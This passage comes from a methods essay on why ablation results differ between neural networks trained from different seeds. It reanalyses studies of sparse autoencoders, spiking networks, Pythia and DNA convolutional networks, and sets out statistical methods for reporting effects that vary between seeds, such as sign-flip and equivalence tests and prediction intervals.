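Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, made that comparison for features instead of heads. Li trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using five seeds in each of three settings. Only the autoencoder's seed varies while the image model stays the same, so any disagreement is about how to divide one network's activations into features.

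Each feature has a direction in activation space. Li paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, over the same images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

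A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes.

| Where the autoencoder was trained | Matched pairs that pass | Pairs that pass when the second autoencoder has random directions |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 0 of 3,200 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 0 of 3,200 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 0 of 3,200 |

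When Li kept the trained autoencoders but shuffled the pairings, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the original matches are not due to chance. However, how often an ablation has the same effect in a network trained from a different seed varies greatly with the setting.

Similar directions are not enough. In DINOv2's layer 6, Li counted 512 pairs as strong matches because their directions agreed well, both for reading from the activations and for writing back to them. Of these, 208 failed. Two features can add the same vector to the activations but do so on different parts of an image. Before the later layers run, the mismatch between two features is

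$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ measures how well they agree on where and how strongly to be active, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths and nearly identical directions ($c = 0.98$), a $\rho$ of 0.85 gives a mismatch of 0.33, which is above the limit of 0.25.

This calculation predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can still miss differences that later layers amplify. One pair had a mismatch of 0.178 at the layer where Li ablated the features but 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

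The same approach could test matched heads in separately trained networks, but a researcher would have to compare the changes in the networks' predictions. Li could subtract one output vector from another because both came from the same image model, whereas separately trained networks don't share internal coordinates.

### Many solutions fit the same data

Networks trained from different seeds can respond differently to the same ablation because training rewards a network for its output, and many internal arrangements give the same output. Bali and colleagues found some evidence of this. The residual stream appeared much more consistent between seeds than the heads that write to it. They measured the two with different similarity scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect if different sets of heads add up to similar totals.

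The two-path network from the first section shows how a difference in starting weights can survive training. Its output is $y = c(px + qx)$. Every training step changes $p$ and $q$ by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. The examples below, like starts A and B, differ only in the starting value of $q$, and all finish with $y = x$.

| Starting value of $q$ | Output with path P ablated | Accuracy with P ablated | Squared error with P ablated |
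|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start A) | $0.15x$ | 100% | 0.7 |
| −0.29 | $0.004x$ | 100% | 1.0 |
| −0.31 | $-0.007x$ | 0% | 1.0 |
| −0.50 (start B) | $-0.10x$ | 0% | 1.2 |

The finished networks at −0.29 and −0.31 are almost the same, yet the accuracy lost to the ablation rises from 0 to 100 percentage points between them. The remaining path's contribution changes smoothly but crosses zero in that range. Such networks would fall into two groups when measured by accuracy, but not when measured by squared error.

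Keskin suggests that the 20 networks followed two qualitatively different courses of training, one leading to recurrent neurons that can do the task alone and the other to lasting dependence on the bypass neurons. The accuracies alone do not establish this. The networks could instead vary continuously in how much the recurrent neurons contribute, with one network falling below the level needed to do the task without the bypass neurons. Measuring how strongly the recurrent neurons' signal favours the correct class in each network would help distinguish the two explanations.

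### Weights that come to rely on one another

Keskin attributes the second course of training to co-adaptation, in which the other weights adjust to an output that already includes the bypass neurons' signal. If the bypass neurons get most answers right early on, the remaining error is small, so the recurrent neurons are less likely to learn a complete solution of their own.

Start B in the two-path network is a simple case of co-adaptation. Path P contributes more than the task requires because it also has to cancel path Q's contribution, which has the wrong sign, so P's value makes sense only in combination with Q's.

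Two of Keskin's other results fit this account. Early in training, the gradients reaching the recurrent weights were about a third smaller on average in networks with bypass neurons than in networks without them. A few networks also failed when Keskin removed the bypass neurons partway through training, although the same networks learned the task when trained without bypass neurons from the start. But Keskin did not trace how the network that collapsed had been trained, so co-adaptation is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for the collapse.

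### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Sometimes the networks differ in a more basic way: only some have learned a given ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing. The share of networks that succeeded was gradually higher in larger models.

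They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights, and continued training the copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Accuracy of the 80 copies on MMLU |
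|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| more than 20% | all around 25% or higher |

Guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy, so the copies near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. The two clusters also appeared in the loss, which is continuous, so this split was not just a product of measuring accuracy, unlike the one in the two-path network. Zhao and colleagues reset only part of each model, so these 80 copies probably differ less than 80 models trained from scratch would.

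Training runs can also differ in when they learn an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, they checked whether a model would continue a repeated sequence correctly. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

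The jump coincided with changes in attention. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, even though all other weights came from the earlier checkpoint, which shows that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Other heads may also have been involved, since the researchers tested only the heads that had helped most when transplanted one at a time.

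An ablation study that compares seeds at a fixed training step can therefore test one network after it has learned an ability and another before it has. Suppose six of ten networks have learned a task and lose 60 points when a certain head is ablated, while the other four perform at chance and lose nothing. The mean drop is 36 points, but no network has a drop near that size. The four zeros also mean something different from the 16 near-zero drops in Keskin's experiment, where every network could do the task before ablation. Reporting each network's performance before ablation next to its drop shows this difference, and testing again later in training can show whether the four were just slower to learn.

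## Statistics for effects that differ between seeds

When networks from different seeds respond differently to the same ablation, a researcher has to decide what to estimate before choosing a test. In Keskin's 20 spiking networks, the effect of removing the bypass neurons looks different depending on which quantity is estimated.

| Question | Quantity | Keskin's result |
|---|---|---|
| How much does ablation harm this network? | Its own drop, $D_s$ | At most 0.002 in 16 networks, 0.369 in the worst |
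| How much harm does it do on average? | Mean drop over seeds, $\mu$ | 0.021 |
| How much does the harm vary? | Standard deviation of the true drops, $\tau$ | About 0.080 |
| How often does training produce a dependent network? | Share of seeds with a drop above a threshold | 1 in 20 above 0.05 |

A researcher can answer the first question with a single trained network. The other three are about a training recipe, meaning the design, data and training method that produce a new network from each seed. The mean matters most to someone who will train many networks and cares about their total loss. Someone who will train only one needs the share, because it is the risk that their network will depend on the component.

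### The seed as the unit of replication

The sample size for any claim about a training recipe is the number of seeds, no matter how many examples each network is tested on. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates a tiny standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) from $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The packets share one simulated network and one seed, so they amount to a single experiment. Statisticians call the mistake of counting them as separate experiments pseudoreplication.

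Keskin's 20 networks each answered 1,000 validation examples. Treating all 20,000 answers as independent would give the mean drop of 0.021 a standard error of about 0.001, which would make it look highly significant. Treating each network as one observation gives a standard error of $0.080/\sqrt{20} = 0.018$, almost as large as the mean drop.

Each network serves as its own control. Its intact and ablated versions share all their other weights, so a network does not look more dependent on the removed part just because it performed worse to begin with. One should therefore calculate the drop in performance for each network before comparing or averaging across seeds.

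A new run must also repeat every random step that the claim covers. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed and then fine-tuned five times, using five other seeds. On all three tasks they examined, the fine-tuning seed accounted for more of the variation in accuracy than the pretraining seed. An experiment that fine-tunes one pretrained model many times captures only the variation due to the fine-tuning seed.

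Most large models have been trained with only one seed, and the available models are not a random sample of those that could exist. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges both problems and recommends model families such as Pythia for studies across seeds.

### Real differences and measurement noise

A simple model separates the sources of variation:

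$$D_s = \mu + u_s + e_s .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean drop over all seeds, $u_s$ is the difference between one network's true drop and that mean, and $e_s$ is measurement error. The variance of $u_s$ is $\tau^2$, and the effects are heterogeneous if $\tau$ is greater than zero.

Measurement error has two sources, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Prediction noise arises when a model's output is partly random, so its answer to the same question can vary. A network that always gives the same answer to the same question has no prediction noise, so its drop on one fixed test set is exact. The standard error of that drop matters when the claim extends to other examples of the same kind.

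To calculate that standard error, one counts the answers that ablation changed. Suppose the test has $m$ examples, ablation turns $b$ right answers into wrong ones, and it turns $c$ wrong answers into right ones. Then

$$D_s = \frac{b-c}{m}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(D_s) = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{m}\,}.$$

Suppose a network's accuracy on 1,000 examples falls from 0.990 to 0.983 because seven right answers became wrong and nothing else changed. The drop is 0.007, with a standard error of 0.0026. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of examples would double the standard error to 0.0052, because it would ignore that the other 993 answers stayed the same.

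The counts also show effects that the drop hides. If ablation spoils 50 answers and corrects 50 others, the drop is zero, though the component clearly affects what the network does. Little of this cancellation was possible in Keskin's networks, which each had only about ten wrong answers to correct.

With a separate test set for each network, the variance $s^2$ of the measured drops is on average $\tau^2$ plus the mean squared standard error. Subtracting gives an estimate of the real variation:

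$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2 - \text{mean of } \mathrm{SE}(D_s)^2 ,$$

or zero if the result is negative. For Keskin's networks $s^2$ is 0.0064 and the noise is only about 0.00001, so nearly all the variation is real.

### When every network takes the same test

Researchers usually test all their networks on the same examples, so subtracting the noise predicted from the number of test examples can remove too much. Some examples are hard for every network, and a test that happens to include more of them lowers all the scores together without adding to the differences between them. Knopov and Shvai saw this in the BERT copies. On a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, the predicted noise was 3.6 times the entire variance between runs.

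Ignoring the noise is also a mistake. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that the variance in test-set accuracy between fully trained networks was 20 times the variance in their underlying accuracy on new data. Networks can make different mistakes on a particular test set and still be about equally accurate on new data.

A crossed design handles both problems. The researcher records the result for every combination of network and example. Let $d_{si}$ be 1 if ablating the component in network $s$ spoils its answer to example $i$, −1 if it corrects the answer, and 0 if nothing changes. The model is

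$$d_{si} = \mu + a_s + b_i + c_{si},$$

where $a_s$ is the network's general sensitivity to the ablation, $b_i$ is the example's sensitivity in all networks, and $c_{si}$ is whatever is peculiar to that combination. With $n$ networks and $m$ examples, one estimates the variance of the last term from what remains after removing the row and column averages:

$$\hat\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{(n-1)(m-1)}\sum_{s,i}\left(d_{si} - \bar d_{s} - \bar d_{i} + \bar d\right)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma_a^2 = s^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_c^2}{m}.$$

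The variance of the mean drop is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}.$$

The last term applies only if the claim covers new test examples. More seeds don't reduce it, and more test examples don't reduce the first term.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used such a design to compare two separately trained agents, one with memory and one without, on finding a ball in small grid worlds. Reveron-Fonseca trained both from the same 30 seeds, tested them on 64 maps and replayed every test three times. The amount of noise depended heavily on how runs were scored.

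| Measure of the gap between the agents | Share of the variance between seeds that is evaluation noise | Seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the end of training | 25% | 11 |
| Average success over the whole of training | 19% | 3 |
| Whether the agent "acquired" the task, yes or no | 76% | 93 |

Replaying the tests changed the yes-or-no verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. For claims about new maps, getting an interval of ±5 points around the difference in final success took 178 seeds instead of 21, because 64 maps were too few.

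The share of dependent networks is also calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, so it can be just as noisy when many drops lie close to the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 avoids this problem in Keskin's experiment because no drop lies between 0.021 and 0.369. With a threshold of 0.02, a few different validation examples could change the verdict for the network whose drop is 0.021.

A study that varies other settings besides the seed needs separate terms for them in its statistical model. *DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) did this for 9,000 training runs of image classifiers that learn from very few examples. It estimated a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.042 for the training settings, such as the learning rate, 0.006 for the seed, and 0.021 for the leftover variation. The seed figure covers only effects that a seed had consistently across all settings. A seed that helped under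 one setting and hurt under another would have added to the leftover variation instead, so seeds may have mattered more than the 0.006 suggests.

### Random-effects estimates and prediction intervals

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, has methods for effects that differ between studies. Random-effects methods treat each study's true effect as a draw from a distribution and estimate the distribution's mean and spread. Researchers can apply these methods to networks trained from different seeds by treating each network as a study.

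These methods usually weight each study by $1/(\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2)$, so that precise studies count for more. This weighting is risky when the effect is a drop in accuracy. If ablation changes none of a network's answers, the estimated standard error of its drop is zero. When $\hat\tau$ is small too, such networks get very large weights and pull the mean towards zero. A plain average avoids this problem when every network is tested on the same number of examples.

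For Keskin's data the 95% confidence interval for the mean drop runs from −0.016 to 0.058. It describes the uncertainty about the average, which is little help in judging what will happen to the next network. A prediction interval is meant for that. The standard version, with $t$ as the usual multiplier for $n-2$ degrees of freedom (2.10 for 20 networks), is

$$\hat\mu \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2} \;=\; 0.021 \pm 2.10\sqrt{0.080^2 + 0.018^2},$$

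or −0.15 to 0.19. Both ends are absurd. The lower one allows ablation to raise accuracy by 15 points in networks that were already 99% accurate. The upper one excludes the drop of 0.369 that Keskin actually observed.

The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and it treats $\hat\tau$ as exact. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, showed that the second assumption makes the standard interval unreliable when there are few studies, and proposed a resampling-based version that did much better in simulations. *pimeta* (2021), which describes software for these methods, adds that coverage can also be poor when heterogeneity is small. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (2025) includes simulations with skewed true effects. But effects that are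 mostly zero and occasionally huge are a different problem from mild skew, and a single mean and spread cannot describe them well.

It is better to describe the two parts separately, as the share of networks that collapse and the average drop among the rest. The next network's drop can be bounded without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. If 21 seeds are drawn in the same way, the last one has at most a 1 in 21 chance of giving the largest drop. So the next network's drop has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than 0.369, the largest drop among the first 20. That bound is not very informative, but 20 networks can't support a much tighter one.

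### Reanalysing the 20 networks

Keskin tested the 20 drops with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reported $W = 15$ and $p = 0.022$. The test ranks the non-zero differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Keskin reports that every non-zero drop was positive (in the direction of harm), so $W$ is the sum of all the ranks. That sum is 15 only when there are five ranks, since $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$. So only five networks contributed to the test, and the other 15 had a drop of exactly zero.

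If harm and benefit were equally likely, all five differences would be positive with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so the exact one-sided p-value is 0.031 and the two-sided value is 0.063. The reported 0.022 comes from approximating the distribution of $W$ with a bell curve. With five differences, $W$ has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 3.71, so 15 is 2.02 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022. The approximation may have been a software default. SciPy, a widely used Python library, discards zero differences and switches to the approximation when a sample with zeros has more than 13 values. Its documentation warns that the result may be inaccurate.

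| Test of the same 20 drops | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon, bell-curve approximation | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Wilcoxon, exact | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Sign test, exact | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Sign-flip test of the mean, exact | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| t-test | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Keskin chose a one-sided test because the hypothesis was directional. Krishnamachari recommends two-sided tests unless there is a strong reason to expect one direction, and ablation sometimes improves a score. With the exact two-sided test, the p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

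The t-test gives a much weaker result because it compares the mean with the spread, and the same network dominates both. The other tests avoid this problem, but only because the size of the collapse doesn't affect their p-values, which would still be 0.031 if the largest drop were 0.022 instead of 0.369. The 15 zeros don't affect the exact p-values either, so five harmed networks out of five would give the same 0.031 as five out of 5,000.

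We therefore can't use any of these p-values to answer an interesting question about the bypass neurons. The network that collapsed is enough to show that a network can come to depend on them. Its drop is about 24 times its standard error of 0.015, so the choice of validation examples can't explain it. To estimate how often this happens, we need to count the networks that depend on these neurons and report their share with an interval.

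### How sign-flip tests work

A sign-flip test measures how surprising the mean drop would be if harm and benefit were equally likely. The researcher lists all $2^n$ ways of attaching plus and minus signs to the $n$ observed drops and calculates the mean for each. The p-value is the fraction of these means at least as extreme as the observed one. Reveron-Fonseca used the two-sided version with 20 seeds, which gives about a million patterns. One contrast favoured the same agent on every seed, so only two patterns were as extreme, and p was 0.000002.

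With few seeds, the sign-flip test can't give a small p-value, because the smallest two-sided value for $n$ seeds is $2/2^n$, which is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained two versions of a text classifier from three shared seeds. The new version was better by 1.03 points on average, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.24, slightly below the minimum of 0.25 because Du sampled the sign patterns at random instead of listing them all. An ordinary unpaired t-test gave 0.003. The high p-value is due to the small number of seeds and is weak evidence about whether the improvement was real. Du still prefers the stricter sign-flip test, because the t-test's small p-value depends on assumptions that can't be checked with three runs.

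Sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests also assume that the differences would be distributed symmetrically around zero if there were no effect. This is reasonable if ablation does nothing and the measured drops are only noise. If the hypothesis is only that the mean drop is zero, the assumption is unjustified, because many small gains and one large loss could average to zero. Krishnamachari recommends the sign test when symmetry is doubtful, although it has less power.

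### How many seeds it takes to see a rare collapse

One collapse among 20 networks gives an estimated rate of 5%, with an exact binomial 95% interval from 0.1% to 25%. Keskin warns against reading much into a single collapse. Keskin's broader count adds the three networks with small drops, which gives four dependent networks, or 20%, with an interval from 6% to 44%.

Small samples of seeds will often miss the effect. If a fraction $p$ of seeds collapse, the chance that none of $n$ seeds collapses is $(1-p)^n$.

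| True share that collapse | Chance that 5 seeds include no collapse | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

If the true collapse rate were 5%, five seeds would show no collapse 77% of the time, and even Keskin's 20 seeds would show none 36% of the time. A researcher with seeds that showed no collapse would have concluded that trained networks hardly need their bypass neurons.

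Estimating how often networks collapse also takes many more networks than observing one collapse. If 3 of 59 networks collapse, the 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate is still about 1% to 14%.

Knopov and Shvai found a similar tail in a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority did markedly worse, and the worst was 8 points below the median. A random sample of ten networks has about a 60% chance of including none from the bottom 5%. These results concern the accuracy of intact networks rather than the drop in accuracy after removing a part, but they show that a handful of runs can miss a long tail.

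### Testing for no dependence

A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that a network can do without a component, because a small study can give a high p-value even when the component matters. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that removing the component has an effect large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest drop in performance that is too small to matter. To conclude that the effect is negligible, the researcher must reject both the hypothesis that the mean drop is above $\delta$ and the hypothesis that it is below $-\delta$. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the mean drop lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

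In Keskin's data, the 90% interval for the mean runs from −0.010 to 0.052. Its upper end is just above the margin of 0.05, so the equivalence test narrowly fails. The t-test does not show a clear average harm, but the data do not establish that harm is absent either.

Such tests need more runs than people expect. Knopov and Shvai began with a comparison of two training methods, with two runs each. The methods differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The test didn't confirm equivalence, but they calculate that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so with two runs per method. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method.

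Their formula, adapted here to a single set of drops with standard deviation $s$, gives the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of success when the true mean drop is zero:

$$n \ge \frac{s^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of seeds needed. With Keskin's $s$ of 0.080, a margin of 0.05 requires about 22 seeds and a margin of 0.01 requires about 550.

In practice, researchers have to estimate $s$ from a pilot study, and the estimate is often too small. In simulated studies using the 1,000 image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai ran pilots of five runs per method, calculated how many runs were needed, and then drew new runs. Equivalence tests designed to succeed 80% of the time succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of the pilot variance raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

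Rare collapses cause a worse problem, because a small sample of seeds often misses them. Suppose 5% of seeds have a drop of 0.37 and the rest have drops close to zero. The true mean drop is then 0.0185, so a test with a margin of 0.01 should not confirm equivalence. But five seeds include no collapse 77% of the time, and the test will then normally confirm equivalence because all the drops are tiny. The test is supposed to make this error at most 5% of the time, but here it does so about three times in four. Knopov and Shvai warn of this problem and advise estimating the frequency of failed runs separately.

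The natural test of the claim that training does not produce networks that depend on this component is a test on the share of trained networks that collapse when it is removed. If none of $n$ networks collapses, the upper 95% confidence limit for that share is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. With 20 networks and no collapses, the limit is about 14%, and it takes 59 networks with no collapses to bring it below 5%.

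### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty in the mean drop by resampling networks. One draws $n$ networks from the $n$ observed ones, allowing repeats, calculates their mean drop, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the 95% confidence interval. Krishnamachari stresses that one must resample whole runs, not the individual observations within them.

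Knopov and Shvai measured the size of this error in simulations, using intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time. When differences between seeds were large, intervals from resampling only test items contained it about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't help. Resampling both runs and items raised this to 84% with two runs per method and close to 95% with five to eight. In a harder setting, where networks agreed closely on individual items, coverage was 73% with two runs and 90% with five.

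Even a correct bootstrap can't produce a collapse that isn't in the sample. If five networks all have drops near zero, every resample will too, and the interval will be misleadingly narrow. For Keskin's data, the bootstrap mean depends mostly on how often the collapsed network was drawn. That network is absent from 36% of resamples, appears once in 38% and appears at least twice in 26%, so the means fall into separate clumps about 0.018 apart.

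### When pairing helps

Subtracting two scores from the same seed removes variation that they share. In Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, the standard error of a paired comparison relative to an unpaired one is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two scores across seeds and $\rho$ is their correlation. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, pairing is worth ten times as many runs. Sharma found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 in an economic simulation run with and without a universal basic income. In one comparison, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired one ran from −0.097 to 0.018 and so included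 zero.

An ablation study automatically pairs the intact and ablated scores, but this may add little precision across seeds. Keskin's intact accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.012, and the ablated ones 0.081. Even with a perfect correlation, pairing could have reduced the standard error by only 16%, because nearly all the variation comes from the ablation. Pairing is still useful for measuring each network's own drop precisely and for identifying which network collapsed.

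The formula is more useful for comparing the target with a matched random control. If some networks are fragile in general, both ablations will hurt them, so subtracting the control's drop from the target's within each network removes the effect of that fragility.

Pairing networks trained separately from the same seed can increase the number of training runs needed. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, with ten seeds each, the correlations between networks with the same seed were −0.23 and −0.44. Planning for matched pairs would have required 36 and 28 training runs, compared with 28 and 20 for independent networks. With so few seeds, the negative correlations may be due to chance, but they are a reason to measure whether pairing helps instead of assuming it does.

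### What to report

The most useful result to publish is the drop for each seed, next to that network's intact score. For 20 networks, this fits in a small table or a plot with 20 points. Readers can then see whether a mean of 0.021 came from 20 similar drops or from one very large drop, which no single summary statistic in Keskin's table would show. Publishing every network's result on every test example also lets others separate real variation from noise.

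The threshold for calling a network dependent should be fixed before anyone sees the drops. Knopov and Shvai suggest setting it at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Reveron-Fonseca planned in advance to require that the agent with memory beat an equally large agent that had a clock but no memory by at least 15 percentage points. The actual difference was 3.3 points, with a p-value of 0.041 after correction for testing several hypotheses. Reveron-Fonseca therefore counted the hypothesis as unsupported, although without the threshold this result could have passed as confirmation that memory matters.

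The same correction matters when a researcher ablates many components in every network, since the largest of many noisy drops will look large by chance. One remedy is to choose the component using some seeds and measure its drop on others.

A report should then give the share of dependent networks with an interval, and can add the mean drop in accuracy with its own interval. Keskin's result would then read: "With a threshold of 0.05, 1 of 20 networks depended on the bypass neurons (5%, 95% interval 0.1% to 25%). That network's accuracy fell by 0.369, and no other network's fell by more than 0.021." Keskin reported how many networks had a drop above 0.05, but did not say whether that threshold was fixed beforehand and gave no interval for the share.

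## Training without the component from the start

Ablation measures how much worse a trained network performs when a part is removed. Someone deciding whether to build the next network without that part needs to know how much worse a network would perform if it had never had it. Training-time ablation measures this, but it requires another training run. The two results can differ several-fold, and either can be larger.

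### Two drops and the gap between them

Let $f_s$ be the network trained from seed $s$ with component $k$, and $g_s$ the network trained from the same seed without it. The drop from ablation and the retraining cost are

$$D_s = M(f_s) - M(f_s^{\setminus k}), \qquad R_s = M(f_s) - M(g_s).$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the intact network's score:

$$D_s - R_s = M(g_s) - M(f_s^{\setminus k}).$$

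With zero ablation, the two networks on the right have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. The ablated network was trained with $k$ present, while $g_s$ was trained without it. The gap is therefore the performance regained by training the remaining weights without $k$.

The gap can be negative. In start A of the two-path network from the first section, removing path P after training causes no drop in performance, but training without P from the start lowers performance by 50 percentage points. Whenever the gap is negative, the ablated network outperforms the one trained without $k$, so the extra loss comes from a failure of learning and not a limit of the design. In start B the gap is positive, because removing P after training causes a drop of 100 points and training without it causes none.

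### Four outcomes

| | A new network without the component does as well | A new network without the component does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation does no harm | Neither this network nor training needs the component, which may be idle or redundant | Needed to learn, not to perform (start A) |
| Ablation does harm | This network depends on the component, but training can find another solution (start B) | This network depends on the component, and training found no full substitute |

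Massive activations resemble start B. These are enormous values that a few tokens take in a few entries of a language model's residual stream. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts tests in which setting them to zero severely damaged a trained model, while setting them to their means did little harm. Training can also produce equally good models that hardly have them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch and varied the normalisation, the step that rescales activations. The largest activation fell from 3,818 in the standard design to 92 and 153 in two variants, and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for GPT-2 trained with extra bias terms in its attention. The resemblance is loose because these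 designs changed how the network works instead of only removing something.

A model trained without a component may do worse than one trained with it even if the task doesn't require that component. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained models of half a billion weights with and without positional embeddings, which tell attention heads how far apart two tokens are. The models without them had a higher loss throughout training, even though earlier researchers had proved that a transformer can work out positions on its own. Gelberg and colleagues traced the difference to slower learning. Without the embeddings, attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, and the gradients that would make it sensitive to position are small.

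A network trained without the component also has fewer weights, and researchers often train it with a learning rate tuned for the full network. Either can make it perform worse for reasons that have little to do with what the component does.

### An eightfold disagreement about the same blocks

Tian trained convolutional networks to label each position in a DNA sequence with one of two ancestral populations. Each convolution uses only a small window of positions, so the networks stack blocks whose windows take in positions spaced further and further apart. Each label can depend on 9 positions with one block and on 2,049 of the sequence's 4,096 positions with all nine.

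To test how much that reach mattered, Tian ablated the eight later blocks in trained networks and also trained one-block networks from the start, using the same data and seeds. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so removing a block is equivalent to setting its output to zero (zero ablation).

| Mean over three seeds | Drop in accuracy from ablation | Retraining cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
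| Simulated genomes, five levels of difficulty | 0.3511 | 0.0423 | 8.3 |
| Sequences spliced from real human genomes | 0.2919 | 0.0181 | 16.1 |

The ratio of 16.1 is very rough because its denominator, the performance lost by retraining without the component, is small and uncertain. Moving the denominator by one standard error in either direction gives ratios from 12 to 24.

The disagreement comes from normalisation layers inside the blocks. Each one subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both taken over the whole sequence:

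$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Every position affects every other position through $\mu$. One position's influence on another is only about 0.00003 of its influence on itself, but adding the same constant to all the inputs leaves $z_t$ unchanged, so the combined influence of all the other inputs must exactly cancel the position's own. The layers therefore give every position a summary of the whole sequence, roughly the share that comes from each population.

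On this task the summary is almost enough to determine the answer. Ancestry switches only about 0.3 times per sequence in the simulated genomes, so most sequences have a single label throughout. A one-block network trained from the start can get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. At the easiest level it scored 0.963, while a one-block network that normalised each position separately scored 0.723.

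Tian confirmed the cause by changing only the normalisation and keeping the task, data and seeds the same:

| Normalisation | Passes on a summary of the sequence when tested? | Drop from ablation | Retraining cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| At each position separately | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Batch (fixed constants after training) | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
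| Instance (along the sequence) | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group (along the sequence and across channels) | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

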